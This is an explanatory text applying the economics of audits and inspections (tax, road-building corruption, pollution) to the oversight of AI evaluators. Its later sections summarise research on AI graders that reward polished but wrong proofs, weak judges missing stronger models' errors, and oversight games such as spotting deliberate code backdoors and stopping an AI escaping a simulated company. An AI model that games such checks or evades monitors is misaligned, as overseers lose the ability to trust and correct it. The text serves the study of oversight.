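Tax authorities audit few people, and yet most people declare most of their income. Suppose a taxpayer hides some income and the authority detects this with probability p. She then owes the tax plus a penalty, which is a share θ of the tax evaded. Hiding the income does not pay if

p × (1 + θ) ≥ 1

This is the deterrence condition again, with the evaded tax as the gain. If the penalty is half the tax, p must be at least 67 percent to deter evasion. Danish authorities audit 4.2 percent of taxpayers and rarely impose fines, so by this formula Danes should hide almost all their income.

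Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2010), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, a draft of an article published in 2011, found that Danish taxpayers hide very little of their income. In 2007 the tax authority thoroughly audited about half of a random sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers and did not audit the rest. Taxpayers did not know about the audits when they filed. Those audited had failed to declare 37 percent of the income that only they could report, such as profits from self-employment, but just 0.3 percent of the income that an employer, bank or other third party had already reported to the authority. Third parties report 95 percent of all Danish income.

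So the audit rate is a poor measure of p, the chance of detection. A computer compares every employee's return with what her employer reported, which makes p nearly 1 for her salary even if no auditor looks at the return. For cash paid to a self-employed plumber, p is much lower than the audit rate, because an auditor may find no trace of the payment.

The formula also needs a correction, because hiding more income can draw attention to what a person has hidden already. If ε is the percentage by which p rises when she hides 1 percent more, she stops when

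p × (1 + θ) × (1 + ε) = 1

A plumber with a part-time salary might hide all his cash income at little risk. To hide more, he would have to leave out part of his salary, and a computer check would detect the omission. An auditor asking about the salary might then find the cash too. At that point ε is very large, so he stops even though p is still low.

The audits led people to report more income the following year. Taxpayers in the audited half declared about 2,550 kroner (roughly $500) more per person than the others, and 91 percent of the increase was income that no third party reports. The increase was almost half the amount the auditors had found. Declarations of income that third parties do report hardly changed, as one would expect if detection was already nearly certain.

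In several laboratory experiments, by contrast, people cheated more just after an audit, largely because they misjudged the chance of another. One possible reason for the difference is that the Danish authority contacts people only when an auditor thinks they owe something, so taxpayers who hear from it learn that audits happen and that auditors find things. The authority also did not tell them it had chosen them at random. In one set of earlier American studies, taxpayers knew they had been picked for special research, so they had little reason to expect another audit. Those studies found no clear effect on later returns.

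In 2008, a month before the filing deadline, the Danish authority also told a third of the employees in an experiment by letter that it would certainly audit their next return. It told another third that it would audit half of the people in their group. The rest got no letter. People in Denmark receive a return already filled in with third-party information and can then change it. Among those who got no letter, 13.4 percent made changes that affected their net income. A letter raised this share by 1.65 percentage points, and nearly all the extra changes increased taxable income.

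The letter promising a certain audit had about twice the effect of the letter promising a 50 percent chance of one. The response was close to proportional, since the increase from the ordinary audit rate to 50 percent is about as large as the increase from 50 to 100 percent. Responses in the call centres were less regular, but workers there had to work out the probability from experience, while the Danish letters stated it. The letters had less effect on people audited the year before, perhaps because they already expected another audit.

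Still, few responded. Most of the employees had little income they could hide, and the audit promised in the letter might not have uncovered it.

### Warning taxpayers in Minnesota

A similar experiment in Minnesota shows that more certain audits can have the wrong effect on some people. In January 1995 the state's revenue department sent letters to 1,724 randomly chosen taxpayers, telling them it would closely examine the returns they were about to file. They had already earned the year's income, so the letter could affect only what they declared.

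*The Minnesota Income Tax Compliance Experiment* (Coleman, 1996), the department's official report, compared year-to-year changes in income and tax between people who got the letter and people who did not. Among people with incomes up to $100,000 who had business or farm income and paid tax in instalments, the letter raised tax payments by $186, or almost 10 percent. For everyone else in that income range, the increase was $36. *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit* (Slemrod, Blumenthal and Christian, 2001) found no statistically significant effect on people without these opportunities to evade.

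Some of the people who responded most strongly seem to have tried to reduce the penalty as well. They paid extra instalments after the letter arrived but before filing their returns, which could spare them a late-payment charge. Coleman used software to search the data for the taxpayers with the largest effects, so this group's estimated response of about $740 each is probably exaggerated.

People with incomes above $100,000 reacted differently. Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod (1998), in *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance*, report that this group's declared income fell sharply relative to that of similar people who got no letter. They suggest that a wealthy taxpayer may see an audit as a negotiation. If she expects to settle between her own figure and the auditor's, she has a reason to start low. Coleman's figures make the result look less certain. The high-income group was small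 and its incomes varied greatly, so the average change could be due to chance. Only a test that ignores the size of extreme changes showed a decline, which was modest, and some people in the group declared more.

In Calvo and Wellisz's model, an inspection reveals how much someone worked, which leaves nothing to negotiate. When the facts are open to argument, the person being inspected can prepare her case, and advance warning gives her more time to do it.

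### Certain audits, uncertain penalties

The largest change in audit probability among these experiments was in Indonesia. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 villages that were about to surface a dirt road with government money. A typical project received about $8,800, more than the village's usual annual budget. Government auditors normally checked about 4 percent of such projects. In 283 villages, chosen at random by subdistrict, officials learned before construction began that auditors would certainly check their project.

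Olken measured corruption independently of the auditors. After construction, his own engineers dug ten holes in each road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken then compared the estimated cost with what the village said it had spent. Some sand blows off trucks and some gravel sinks into the ground, so he also built four short roads without any theft to see how much material is normally lost.

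On average, 24 percent of spending was unaccounted for. Raising the audit probability from 4 to 100 percent reduced the unaccounted share by about eight percentage points, which implies a fall from roughly 28 to 20 percent. Under Tirole's argument about collusion, the audits could have had no effect, because officials could have shared the money with the auditors. Some may have done so, but the effect was still substantial.

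Even so, more than two thirds of the missing money stayed missing when an audit was certain. One reason is that auditors seldom found proof of theft, and most of their findings concerned procedure, such as incomplete paperwork. Prosecutions of village officials were rare. The more realistic penalties were embarrassment when the auditors read their report aloud at a village meeting, or having to return the money in public. The deterrence condition can therefore fail even when the checking probability is 1.

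Officials in the audited villages also benefited in another way, by giving more of the project's jobs to their relatives. Auditors who compare receipts with materials can't easily object to that, because the relatives may have done the work. Measuring only missing money therefore overstates how much the audits reduced corruption, as counting only the fish on display did in Chile.

Audits can also deter people whom nobody plans to audit. Olken gave all the study villages in a subdistrict the same treatment because officials talk to each other, and those in neighbouring villages might have expected an audit too. He found no sign that the effect spread beyond the subdistrict. To make the threat believable, auditors visited one village in each treated subdistrict during construction. An owner who can make only a few checks could do the same by making one early, where many of her employees will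 hear about it.

Olken also tested whether villagers could do the checking. He had hundreds of invitations distributed to the meetings where officials account for their spending, and attendance rose by about 40 percent. Missing wages fell, but missing materials did not, and the total amount missing did not change significantly. Villagers who had worked on the road had a strong interest in whether the project paid them, but hardly anyone had as strong a reason to check how much gravel was delivered.

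### Choosing whom to inspect

So far, more checking has led to less misconduct, at least among people who could get away with it. The response was much weaker in an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*) worked with the environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at some industrial plants. The regulator had to assign the extra inspections at random. Compliance with pollution limits improved only slightly.

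Duflo and colleagues think this was because the random inspections went to the wrong plants. When officials chose which plants to inspect, they concentrated on those they expected to be dirtiest. Some of these might receive ten visits a year, while half of all plants received fewer than one. The random visits found fewer extreme violators. Duflo and colleagues also built a model of the regulator's decisions and used the experiment to estimate its main quantities. In the model's simulations, inspections assigned by officials reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That comparison depends on the model, because the experiment did not directly compare two groups with equal numbers of inspections.

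An invented example shows why targeting helps. Suppose 90 plants each gain 0.5 by polluting, ten plants each gain 5, and any plant caught polluting loses 10. To deter them all, an inspector must check each of the 90 with a probability of 5 percent and each of the ten with a probability of 50 percent. If she makes 20 visits and chooses plants at random, each plant has a 20 percent chance of being checked, which is four times what is needed for the 90 and too low to deter the ten. If she knew which plants gained more, she could deter all of them with 9.5 visits on average.

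In Calvo and Wellisz's model, the owner gains nothing from this kind of targeting because everyone in a given layer is alike. If people differ, supervisors can check some more often than others, as long as the timing is unpredictable. The Gujarat regulator could visit a dirty plant ten times a year and still choose the dates at random.

How well targeted inspections work depends on what the regulator knows about each plant. Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator knew little about how much each plant polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Some random inspections are therefore useful, because officials who visit only the plants they already suspect will not discover other polluters.

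### If some people work anyway

The call centre results differ most from Calvo and Wellisz's model in how many callers did not respond when the chance of an audit changed. If all callers had cared only about their expected pay, as employees in the model do, those who saw no checks would have had no financial reason to make an honest call when an invented one paid the same.

Nagin and colleagues describe two other kinds of people. Some have a conscience and would feel bad about cheating even if nobody checked. Others act on impulse and give little weight to later penalties, so frequent checks do little to restrain them unless punishment follows quickly. Another part of the Minnesota experiment provides some evidence for the first kind. The revenue department sent about 20,000 taxpayers a letter saying that most people pay what they owe. Coleman found that the letter modestly increased the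 income they reported, though he notes that some readers may have taken it as a hint of an audit.

Conscientious workers would substantially change the economics of supervision only if they were a majority. In the earlier all-or-nothing example, a wage of 5 got all five cleaners to work and left a profit of 10. Suppose three of the five would work regardless, for a wage of 1 that just covers their effort. The owner could pay everyone 1 and never check. The three cleaners would bring in 7 each and wages would total 5, so she would earn 16 and have the week free to clean offices herself.

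At those figures she could keep hiring without any supervisors, since the average cleaner brings in 4.2 and costs 1. Supervision would not limit the company's size because the company would hardly need it. A lapse by one manager would also do less damage, since 60 percent of the cleaners below that manager would keep working without being checked, instead of none.

The 60 percent matches the share of callers at the unchecked site who did not increase their cheating, but that share is a generous estimate of how many people are honest without supervision. Some of the 23 may not have noticed that the reports had stopped, and others may already have been cheating as much as they wanted. They had also joined a company that checked its staff. A company known for never checking would attract more people who intend to do no work, and colleagues who see them collect the same wage might stop working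 too.

Some theories that Nagin and colleagues discuss predict that close supervision makes honest employees feel distrusted. If so, an owner who checks more often could get less effort from employees who didn't need checking. The experiment could not test this, because at first the audit rates callers saw stayed the same or fell, and the one later increase, from zero to 10 percent, only restored the rate they were used to.

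## What if the inspector cannot tell good work from bad?

Calvo and Wellisz assume that inspections are accurate, but real inspectors miss some bad work and object to some good work. The detection rate, d, is the chance that an inspection flags bad work, and the false-alarm rate, f, is the chance that it flags good work. If the checking probability is p and a person loses L whenever an inspector flags her work, bad work costs her p × d × L on average, and good work costs her p × f × L. Bad work therefore does not pay if

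p × (d − f) × L ≥ G

where G is the gain from bad work. This is the deterrence condition, adjusted for the inspector's mistakes.

Suppose p is 0.1, L is 20 and G is 1. With a perfect inspector, good work reduces the worker's expected loss by 2, which exceeds the gain of 1 from bad work. If the inspector flags 60 percent of bad work and 20 percent of good work, good work reduces the expected loss by only 0.8, so the worker is better off doing bad work.

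| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Expected loss avoided at p = 0.1 | Checking probability needed | Average penalty for good work at that probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 5% | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 12.5% | 0.5 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 50% | 2.0 |
| 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.04 | Over 100% | – |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 | No number is enough | – |

More checks can make up for a moderately poor inspector. But if d − f is below 0.05 in this example, even checking everything is not enough. If d equals f, checks have no effect on the choice between good and bad work.

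False alarms also make honest work less attractive. At the lowest checking probability that deters bad work, people who do good work still lose G × f/(d − f) on average, so the employer has to pay them more to make up for it. In the earlier all-or-nothing example, a cleaner brings in 7 and her effort costs 1. With d at 0.6 and f at 0.2, the owner could earn at most 5 by supervising, with one or two cleaners. She could earn 7 by cleaning instead, so she would not hire anyone.

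### Work that only looks good

People can also learn what impresses an inspector. Suppose a cleaner can do nothing, clean the office properly for an effort of 1, or just polish the desks and spray air freshener for an effort of 0.2. The inspector flags 90 percent of untouched offices, 10 percent of clean ones and 5 percent of polished ones. With p at 0.1 and L at 20, the cleaner's effort plus expected loss is 1.8 for doing nothing, 1.2 for cleaning properly and 0.3 for polishing, so she polishes.

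More inspections make this worse because the detection rate for this kind of bad work is lower than the false-alarm rate. If p rises to 0.5, proper cleaning costs 2.0 and polishing costs 0.7, so the advantage of polishing grows from 0.9 to 1.3.

AI evaluators can have the same weakness. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) tested an AI model that grades mathematical proofs. Its errors were roughly balanced, with marks more than a point too high for 10.8 percent of proofs and more than a point too low for 12.2 percent. But in 50 badly graded proofs, it tended to reward polished structure and technical vocabulary without checking the conditions the argument depended on. Training a model on such grades could teach it to write proofs that look impressive but are wrong.

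Good average results can hide this problem. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), an automatic grader's scores for 170 models had a correlation of 0.87 with human experts' scores. The grader can therefore rank models much as experts do, but it sometimes missed high-level logical errors and penalized correct but unconventional solutions. The paper recommends using it alongside human graders when the grade of an individual proof matters.

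### Tired inspectors and familiar ones

An inspector's detection rate can change during the day. Ibanez and Toffel (2017), in *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, analysed thousands of food safety inspections. Inspectors cited 3.15 percent fewer violations with each successive inspection in a day, or about 12 percent fewer by the fifth. They cited 5.07 percent fewer when an inspection might make them finish work late. Further tests indicated that this was not because they left cleaner establishments until last.

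For every violation an inspector had found at her previous stop, she also cited 1.51 percent more violations at the next establishment, although the two were unrelated. In the published version, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (2020), Ibanez and Toffel estimate that inspectors would detect 11 percent more violations if this effect doubled and the effects of the daily schedule disappeared.

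A citation count alone does not show whether an inspector finds more real violations or raises more false alarms. But finding and documenting a violation takes effort, so it is reasonable to think tired inspectors err mostly by missing violations.

Familiarity seems to matter more. Jin and Lee (2014), in *A Tale of Repetition*, studied 426,831 unannounced restaurant inspections in Florida. Inspectors who were new to a restaurant reported 9.4 violations on average, 27 percent more than inspectors who had been there before. When the new inspectors returned, their counts fell sharply.

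Jin and Lee found two reasons for this. Inspectors differ greatly in how strict they are and in what they look for, so restaurants learn to fix whatever their usual inspector cares about. Inspectors also seem to look less carefully once they know a place. Even after adjusting for differences between inspectors, Jin and Lee found that a new inspector reported 13 to 18 percent more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit.

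They think corruption is an unlikely explanation. Only 1.6 percent of regular inspections led to a fine, a separate office set the amount, and a restaurant willing to pay a bribe would have had reason to do so on the first visit.

What an inspector checks can therefore be predictable even when the timing of the visit is a surprise. A restaurant that knows its inspector always checks the refrigerators and never the drains faces a high detection rate for refrigerator problems and a low one for drain problems. Training could make inspectors more alike, but it would not stop their attention from fading. Rotating inspectors helps with both problems. Tirole saw moving officials between posts as a way to prevent collusion, and the Florida results suggest that it helps even when everyone is honest.

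### Auditors with a reason not to look

An inspector may recognize bad work but prefer not to report it. In Gujarat, industrial plants with high pollution potential had to hire and pay an outside auditor to measure their emissions. They typically paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost about 40,000 to do properly, so auditors probably skipped some of the measurements. Duflo and colleagues report in a summary of their research that auditors found 7 percent of plants over the limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, when 59 percent were. The auditors therefore caught at most about 12 percent of the plants that were over the limit.

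*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a reform in a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For about half of them, the researchers chose the auditor at random and paid a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew this percentage but not which readings the engineers would repeat. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

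Under the reform, auditors became 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Those who also worked for plants outside the reform during the same period continued to report less accurately there, so their earlier failures were not just a matter of skill. Plants under the reform reduced pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties.

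Here, checks on auditors made the plants below them behave better, as Calvo and Wellisz's hierarchy requires. But the experiment tested the whole reform at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the random rechecks. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without random assignment, for example, an auditor could still win business through a reputation for leniency. The Gujarat government adopted the reforms in January 2015.

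### Rare faults and planted ones

Successful deterrence makes an inspector's job harder, because faults become rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pieces of work are bad, and an inspector flags 60 percent of bad work and 20 percent of good work. She flags 60 bad pieces and 1,980 good ones, so 97 percent of her alarms are false. She may reasonably start to dismiss her own suspicions, but then she will miss more real faults.

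Court records show that reviewers miss serious but uncommon faults. If a person sued for a debt does not respond, an American court can rule for the creditor after checking the paperwork. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, re-examined 188 such cases that a Los Angeles court had approved. In 4 percent, they found a major defect that should have prevented the judgment, such as a claim filed too late. Another 10 percent contained inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount awarded, and 32 percent contained errors that should have been corrected before the judgment.

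Rarity is only one possible reason. Another is lack of time, since the court's attorneys had about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements, while the researchers' assistants took 14. The study looked only at approved cases, so it does not show what share of defects the court caught.

An organization can measure that share by planting known faults, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of passengers' bags. It can calculate the detection rate from the planted faults and the false-alarm rate from items known to be sound. Planted faults also give inspectors something to find, which may help them stay alert. Duflo and colleagues note a similar theoretical proposal by Rahman, in which an employer secretly changes conditions and sees whether the monitor reports the change. In Gujarat, repeating the auditors' readings served much the same purpose,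 because pollution varies without anyone deliberately changing it.

*EduPanel* (2026) tested how well people check an AI evaluator that rates videos of teaching. The researchers inserted errors into the evaluator's output. Education experts caught 44 percent of these errors and objected to 10 percent of the correct output. They caught 51 percent of errors in which the evaluator wrongly reported something, but only 40 percent of those in which it overlooked something. With d at 0.44 and f at 0.10, a checking probability of 0.1 and a loss of 20 would give an expected loss of 0.68, too little to deter a gain of 1.

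*Time to REFLECT* (2026) did something similar with AI models that judge the work of AI research agents. It introduced a fault into an agent's work and tested whether judges responded to the difference between the original and the faulty version. The best overall scores were 45.7 percent for faults in reasoning, 54.5 percent for tool use and 47.5 percent for the final report. Several leading models were better at noticing structural errors than unsupported claims. An overall score can therefore be misleading if the judge tends to miss the kinds of fault that matter most.

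As with the test tasks in crowdsourcing, planted faults are a fair test only if inspectors cannot recognize them.

### When the judge is weaker than the author

A restaurant inspector usually knows what a clean kitchen looks like, but an AI model may be more capable than the person or model that checks its work.

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had 15 AI models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judge each other's solutions without seeing the correct answers. The judges usually accepted correct solutions, but they missed more errors when a stronger model had written the solution. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68 percent of the wrong mathematical solutions written by the small model Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17 percent of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. With a checking probability of 0.1 and a loss of 20 when work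 is rejected, that difference would reduce a worker's expected loss from bad work from 1.36 to 0.34, even if the inspector never rejected good work.

Weak models often contradicted themselves or made other obvious slips. Strong models tended to make a mistake early, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it, so the solution looked sound.

Harder problems also led to more false alarms. Judges often solved the problem themselves and compared the answers, and on hard problems their own answers were more often wrong. Stronger judges did not help much on hard problems. On hard mathematics problems, the average of the rates at which judges accepted correct solutions and rejected wrong ones levelled off at about 65 percent, which gives a d − f of only 0.30. Newer models have overtaken all the models tested, but the results suggest that a judge's detection rate depends on how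 capable the author is as well as on the judge.

A model that evaluates work may also share the blind spots of whoever did the work. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) found that a model was a less accurate judge on questions where it had failed to improve a flawed answer by itself than on questions where it had succeeded. If the evaluator is a copy of the model that did the work, it is therefore most likely to fail on the questions where the model cannot improve its own answers, which is where an evaluator is most needed.

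Engels and colleagues estimated how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They measured general ability with Elo ratings, the chess system in which a player rated 400 points higher should win about ten games out of eleven. AI models played four games in which an overseer tries to catch or resist an opponent. The table shows the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the opponent's general rating is 400 points higher, with the best number of intermediate overseers.

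| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right side after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a deliberate flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Success generally falls further as the gap widens. Debate looks best, but a judge who picks a side at random is already right half the time. An inspector who was right 51.7 percent of the time about both good and bad work would have a d − f of only 0.034. With L at 20, even checking everything would produce an expected loss of 0.68.

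These estimates are rough because they come from lines fitted to the results of simplified games. The games also differed in ways that could help designers. In debates, overseers became better judges as their general ability increased, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, stronger opponents did better mainly because they more often produced a flaw that worked. Their working flaws were no harder to spot than weaker models' flaws.

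### Making checking easier than doing

A weaker inspector may still be good enough if checking is easier than doing the work. For example, finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, but anyone with a calculator can multiply them to check the answer. Developers can try to make other work easier to check by breaking it into small parts, giving the inspector tools, or having another model look for faults.

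The court study combined the first two. Worledge and colleagues built an AI assistant that checks each legal requirement separately and cites the passages it relied on. In an experiment with 66 law students, those who used it were 6.0 percent more accurate and 25.9 percent faster. An inspector who needs a quarter less time per case can check a third more cases. For the inspector with a d of 0.6 and an f of 0.2, that would raise the checking probability from 0.1 to 0.133 and the expected loss from 0.8 to 1.07. This would be enough to deter bad work even without the gain in accuracy.

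How the tool presents its findings matters. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) asked people to check the facts in sentences written by Google's Gemini models. People were right 75.1 percent of the time on average, and an AI checker was right 87.7 percent of the time. But on the sentences where the AI was least confident, a majority vote of several people was right 71.3 percent of the time, compared with 60.5 percent for the AI. Leaving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent, and also showing people the evidence the AI had found raised it to 91.3 percent.

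Showing people the AI's verdict with its reasoning or confidence made them too ready to agree when it was wrong. Showing evidence also stopped helping as people gained practice. Once their unaided accuracy had risen to 82.7 percent, seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than working alone.

Debate adds a model to critique the answer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve programming and logic problems and argue for its solution. The critic then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The judge's score gave equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. In three of five pairs of models, debate raised that score by 7 to 16 points compared with hearing only from the model that wrote the solution. It made no significant difference in the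 other two.

In the three successful pairs, judges accepted 7.3 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected correct ones about as often. Debate therefore raised d − f by up to 0.10, which would increase the expected loss by up to 0.2 at a checking probability of 0.1 and a loss of 20. Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement, so a single critique would do almost as well as a longer debate.

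The models in all five pairs were better at checking solutions than at producing them, but that alone was not enough for debate to help. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing errors and the judge tested the critic's claims. In one of the unsuccessful pairs, the judge verified the solution in 67 to 82 percent of the reviewed cases without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one, when it mostly summarized the critic's argument. These conditions are tentative because they are based on only five pairs, and Elasky and colleagues tested only problems with answers that a program can check.

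Checking the same work several times can also help, but not much unless false alarms are rare. Suppose each check flags 60 percent of false claims and 20 percent of true ones, and a claim fails if any of three independent checks flags it. The detection rate d rises to 94 percent, but the false-alarm rate f rises to 49 percent, so d − f increases only from 0.40 to 0.45. If each check flagged 2 percent of true claims instead, three checks would raise d − f from 0.58 to 0.88.

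Checks made in conversation with an AI may not be independent, because the AI's answers can influence what the person asks next. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives conditions under which a person can rely on such a conversation, based on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. The limit on how often false claims pass must therefore hold after every possible course of the conversation, including one that leads the person away from the fault.

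## What can sparse random checks on AI evaluators achieve?

Suppose AI evaluators grade a million pieces of work and people check 3,000 of the grades, chosen at random. If the evaluators make a particular kind of mistake once in every 1,000 grades, the people have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one case, because 1 − 0.999^3000 is 0.95. This assumes they recognize the mistake when they see it.

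The same 3,000 checks do little to deter careless grading. Each grade has a 0.3 percent chance of being checked, so under the deterrence condition an evaluator that gains 1 from a careless grade must lose more than 333 when caught.

Random checks can both measure how often evaluators err and deter them from misgrading. The precision of the measurement depends on the number of checks, but deterrence depends on the fraction of work checked. If the workload grows from a million grades to a billion, 3,000 random checks measure the error rate as precisely as before, but the loss from being caught must rise to 333,333 times the gain from misgrading for deterrence to work.

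### How many checks an estimate needs

If people check n grades and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. This bound comes from setting (1 − e)^n, the chance of n clean checks in a row when the error rate is e, to 5 percent and solving for e. The bound is about 1 percent after 300 clean checks and about 0.1 percent after 3,000. If the people checking catch only 60 percent of errors, it rises to about 5/n.

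When errors are common enough to count, the margin of error at 95 percent confidence is

1.96 × √(e × (1 − e)/n)

Measuring an error rate of 10 percent to within 2 percentage points therefore takes 1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9/0.02², or 864 checks. The total number of grades hardly matters, since 5,000 grades would take 737 checks and a million or a billion would take 864. The number of layers doesn't matter either, because a person checks the final result however many evaluators have handled it.

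Halving the margin of error to 1 percentage point takes four times as many checks, or 3,457. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 grades, 3,000 checks would probably reveal it, but estimating its rate to within a fifth of the true value would take about 96,000.

An estimate also applies only to the period and the version of the evaluator that people sampled. If the developer replaces the evaluator, the old checks provide little evidence about the new one.

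### Checking the final result or each layer

Suppose work passes through five layers of AI evaluators, each layer loses 2 percent of what it should preserve, and later layers correct none of these losses. The total share lost is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 9.6 percent. People can measure this total to within 2 percentage points by randomly checking 864 final results. They don't need to know how the losses combine, and the final results would already reflect any corrections by later layers.

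Checks of final results don't show which layer has the problem. But if people divide 864 checks equally among the five layers, each layer gets about 173, and the margin of error is about 2 points, too large to distinguish a layer that loses 2 percent from one that loses nothing. Measuring each layer to within 1 point would take about 750 checks per layer, or nearly 3,800 in all.

If the developer records what each layer received and passed on, people can save work by checking final results first and tracing only the failures back through the layers. In this example, 864 checks would reveal about 83 failures, or roughly 17 from each layer. A layer that caused half of all failures would be easy to identify.

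### Correcting AI judgments with a few human ones

A developer usually has an AI evaluator's judgment on every piece of work and a human judgment on only a few. The AI judgments alone can be badly wrong on average. The evaluator from the earlier example, with a detection rate d of 60 percent and a false-alarm rate f of 20 percent, flags 24 percent of all work when only 10 percent is bad. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) sets out a correction that amounts to

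share of bad work = (share flagged − f)/(d − f)

Here the formula gives (0.24 − 0.20)/0.40, or 10 percent. The developer estimates d and f from cases that people have labelled. Because the formula divides by d − f, small errors in these estimates can change the result a lot when the evaluator is poor. If the developer put f at 22 percent instead of 20, the estimated share of bad work would fall to about 5 percent.

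Values of d and f measured on one model can be wrong for another. Zhou and colleagues' judge caught 68 percent of a weak model's errors but 17 percent of a strong one's. If it also rejects 5 percent of correct solutions, and the strong model is wrong 10 percent of the time, the judge rejects 6.2 percent of the strong model's solutions. The formula, using the detection rate from the weak model, then gives an error rate of 1.9 percent for the strong model.

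Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar failure in real data. When one AI judge assessed two models' answers to biology questions, d − f was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other. Using a shared correction to compare them made the less accurate model appear better, with high apparent confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring d − f separately for each model before trusting any comparison.

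Prediction-powered inference is another way to combine the two kinds of judgment, and it uses fresh human checks for each model. It has three steps:

1. Take the evaluator's average judgment over all the work.
2. Have people judge a random sample.
3. Add the average difference between the human and AI judgments on that sample.

Suppose a better evaluator, with d at 90 percent and f at 5 percent, flags 13.5 percent of a million pieces of work. People check 1,000 of the million and find that 11.0 percent are bad, when the true share is 10 percent. The evaluator flagged 14.4 percent of that sample, more than it flagged overall, so the sample probably contains a larger share of bad work than the full million. The combined estimate is 13.5 + (11.0 − 14.4), or 10.1 percent, which is much closer to the true share than the estimate from human checks alone.

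With a poor evaluator, the third step can add more random error than it removes. Giving the AI judgments less weight fixes this. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, explain how to choose the weight so that the result is never less precise than human checks alone. They also prove that when judgments are pass or fail and people check a uniformly random sample, no other unbiased method does better.

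### How few human checks are enough?

The share of human checks that an evaluator can save is at most the squared correlation between its judgments and the human ones. The table gives this share for several hypothetical evaluators when 10 percent of the work is bad and the supply of AI judgments is unlimited. The last column shows how many human checks are still needed to measure the share of bad work to within 2 percentage points.

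| Bad work flagged | Good work flagged | AI judgments that are correct | Human checks saved | Human checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evaluator | – | – | 0% | 864 |
| 60% | 20% | 78% | 8% | 796 |
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 39% | 527 |
| 100% | 11% | 90% | 44% | 480 |
| 90% | 5% | 94.5% | 56% | 383 |
| 99% | 1% | 99% | 90% | 89 |

Dorner and colleagues' main result is that an evaluator no more accurate than the model it evaluates can save at most half of the human checks. In the example, the model is right 90 percent of the time. An equally accurate evaluator might catch every bad answer, but all its mistakes would then be false alarms, and there would be as many false alarms as bad answers. Half of its flags would be wrong, so people would still have to do much of the checking.

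A high rate of agreement with people does not guarantee savings. An evaluator that approved everything would agree with them 90 percent of the time here and save nothing. Weak evaluators can also rank models in the wrong order. Suppose several models answer yes-or-no questions, and each gets right every question the judge gets right, plus some the judge gets wrong. Better models then disagree with the judge more often, so the best model receives the lowest score.

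Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on multiple-choice questions and on comparisons of chatbots' replies. With pass-or-fail judgments, the possible savings stayed below half except when the leading models of the time judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. The savings rose somewhat when the judge could express its confidence as a probability, but they were still below half when the model being judged was stronger than the judge.

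The limit matters most for a developer's newest model, because older evaluators may be less capable than that model. It does not apply when judging an answer is much easier than producing one, or when the developer has enough data to train a specialized evaluator. An evaluator that makes half as many mistakes as the model could reduce the number of human checks by up to three quarters. Even then, the developer needs some human checks to measure the evaluator's accuracy.

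### How people check AI graders now

Many developers and researchers do less than this. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that most systems either treat AI judgments as correct or adjust them by rules of thumb, such as asking the judge in several ways. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a study of what AI judges need to see, lists as a limitation that no human audited any scoring decision, although some of its tests used already labeled data.

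*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tested AI judges on 54 directories of code. Human experts scored 15 of the directories, and a model calibrated on those scores labelled the other 39, so most of the agreement figures compare one AI with another. Fifteen is also a small sample. Even if the labelling model had matched the experts on all of 15 new cases, its error rate could still have been as high as 18 percent.

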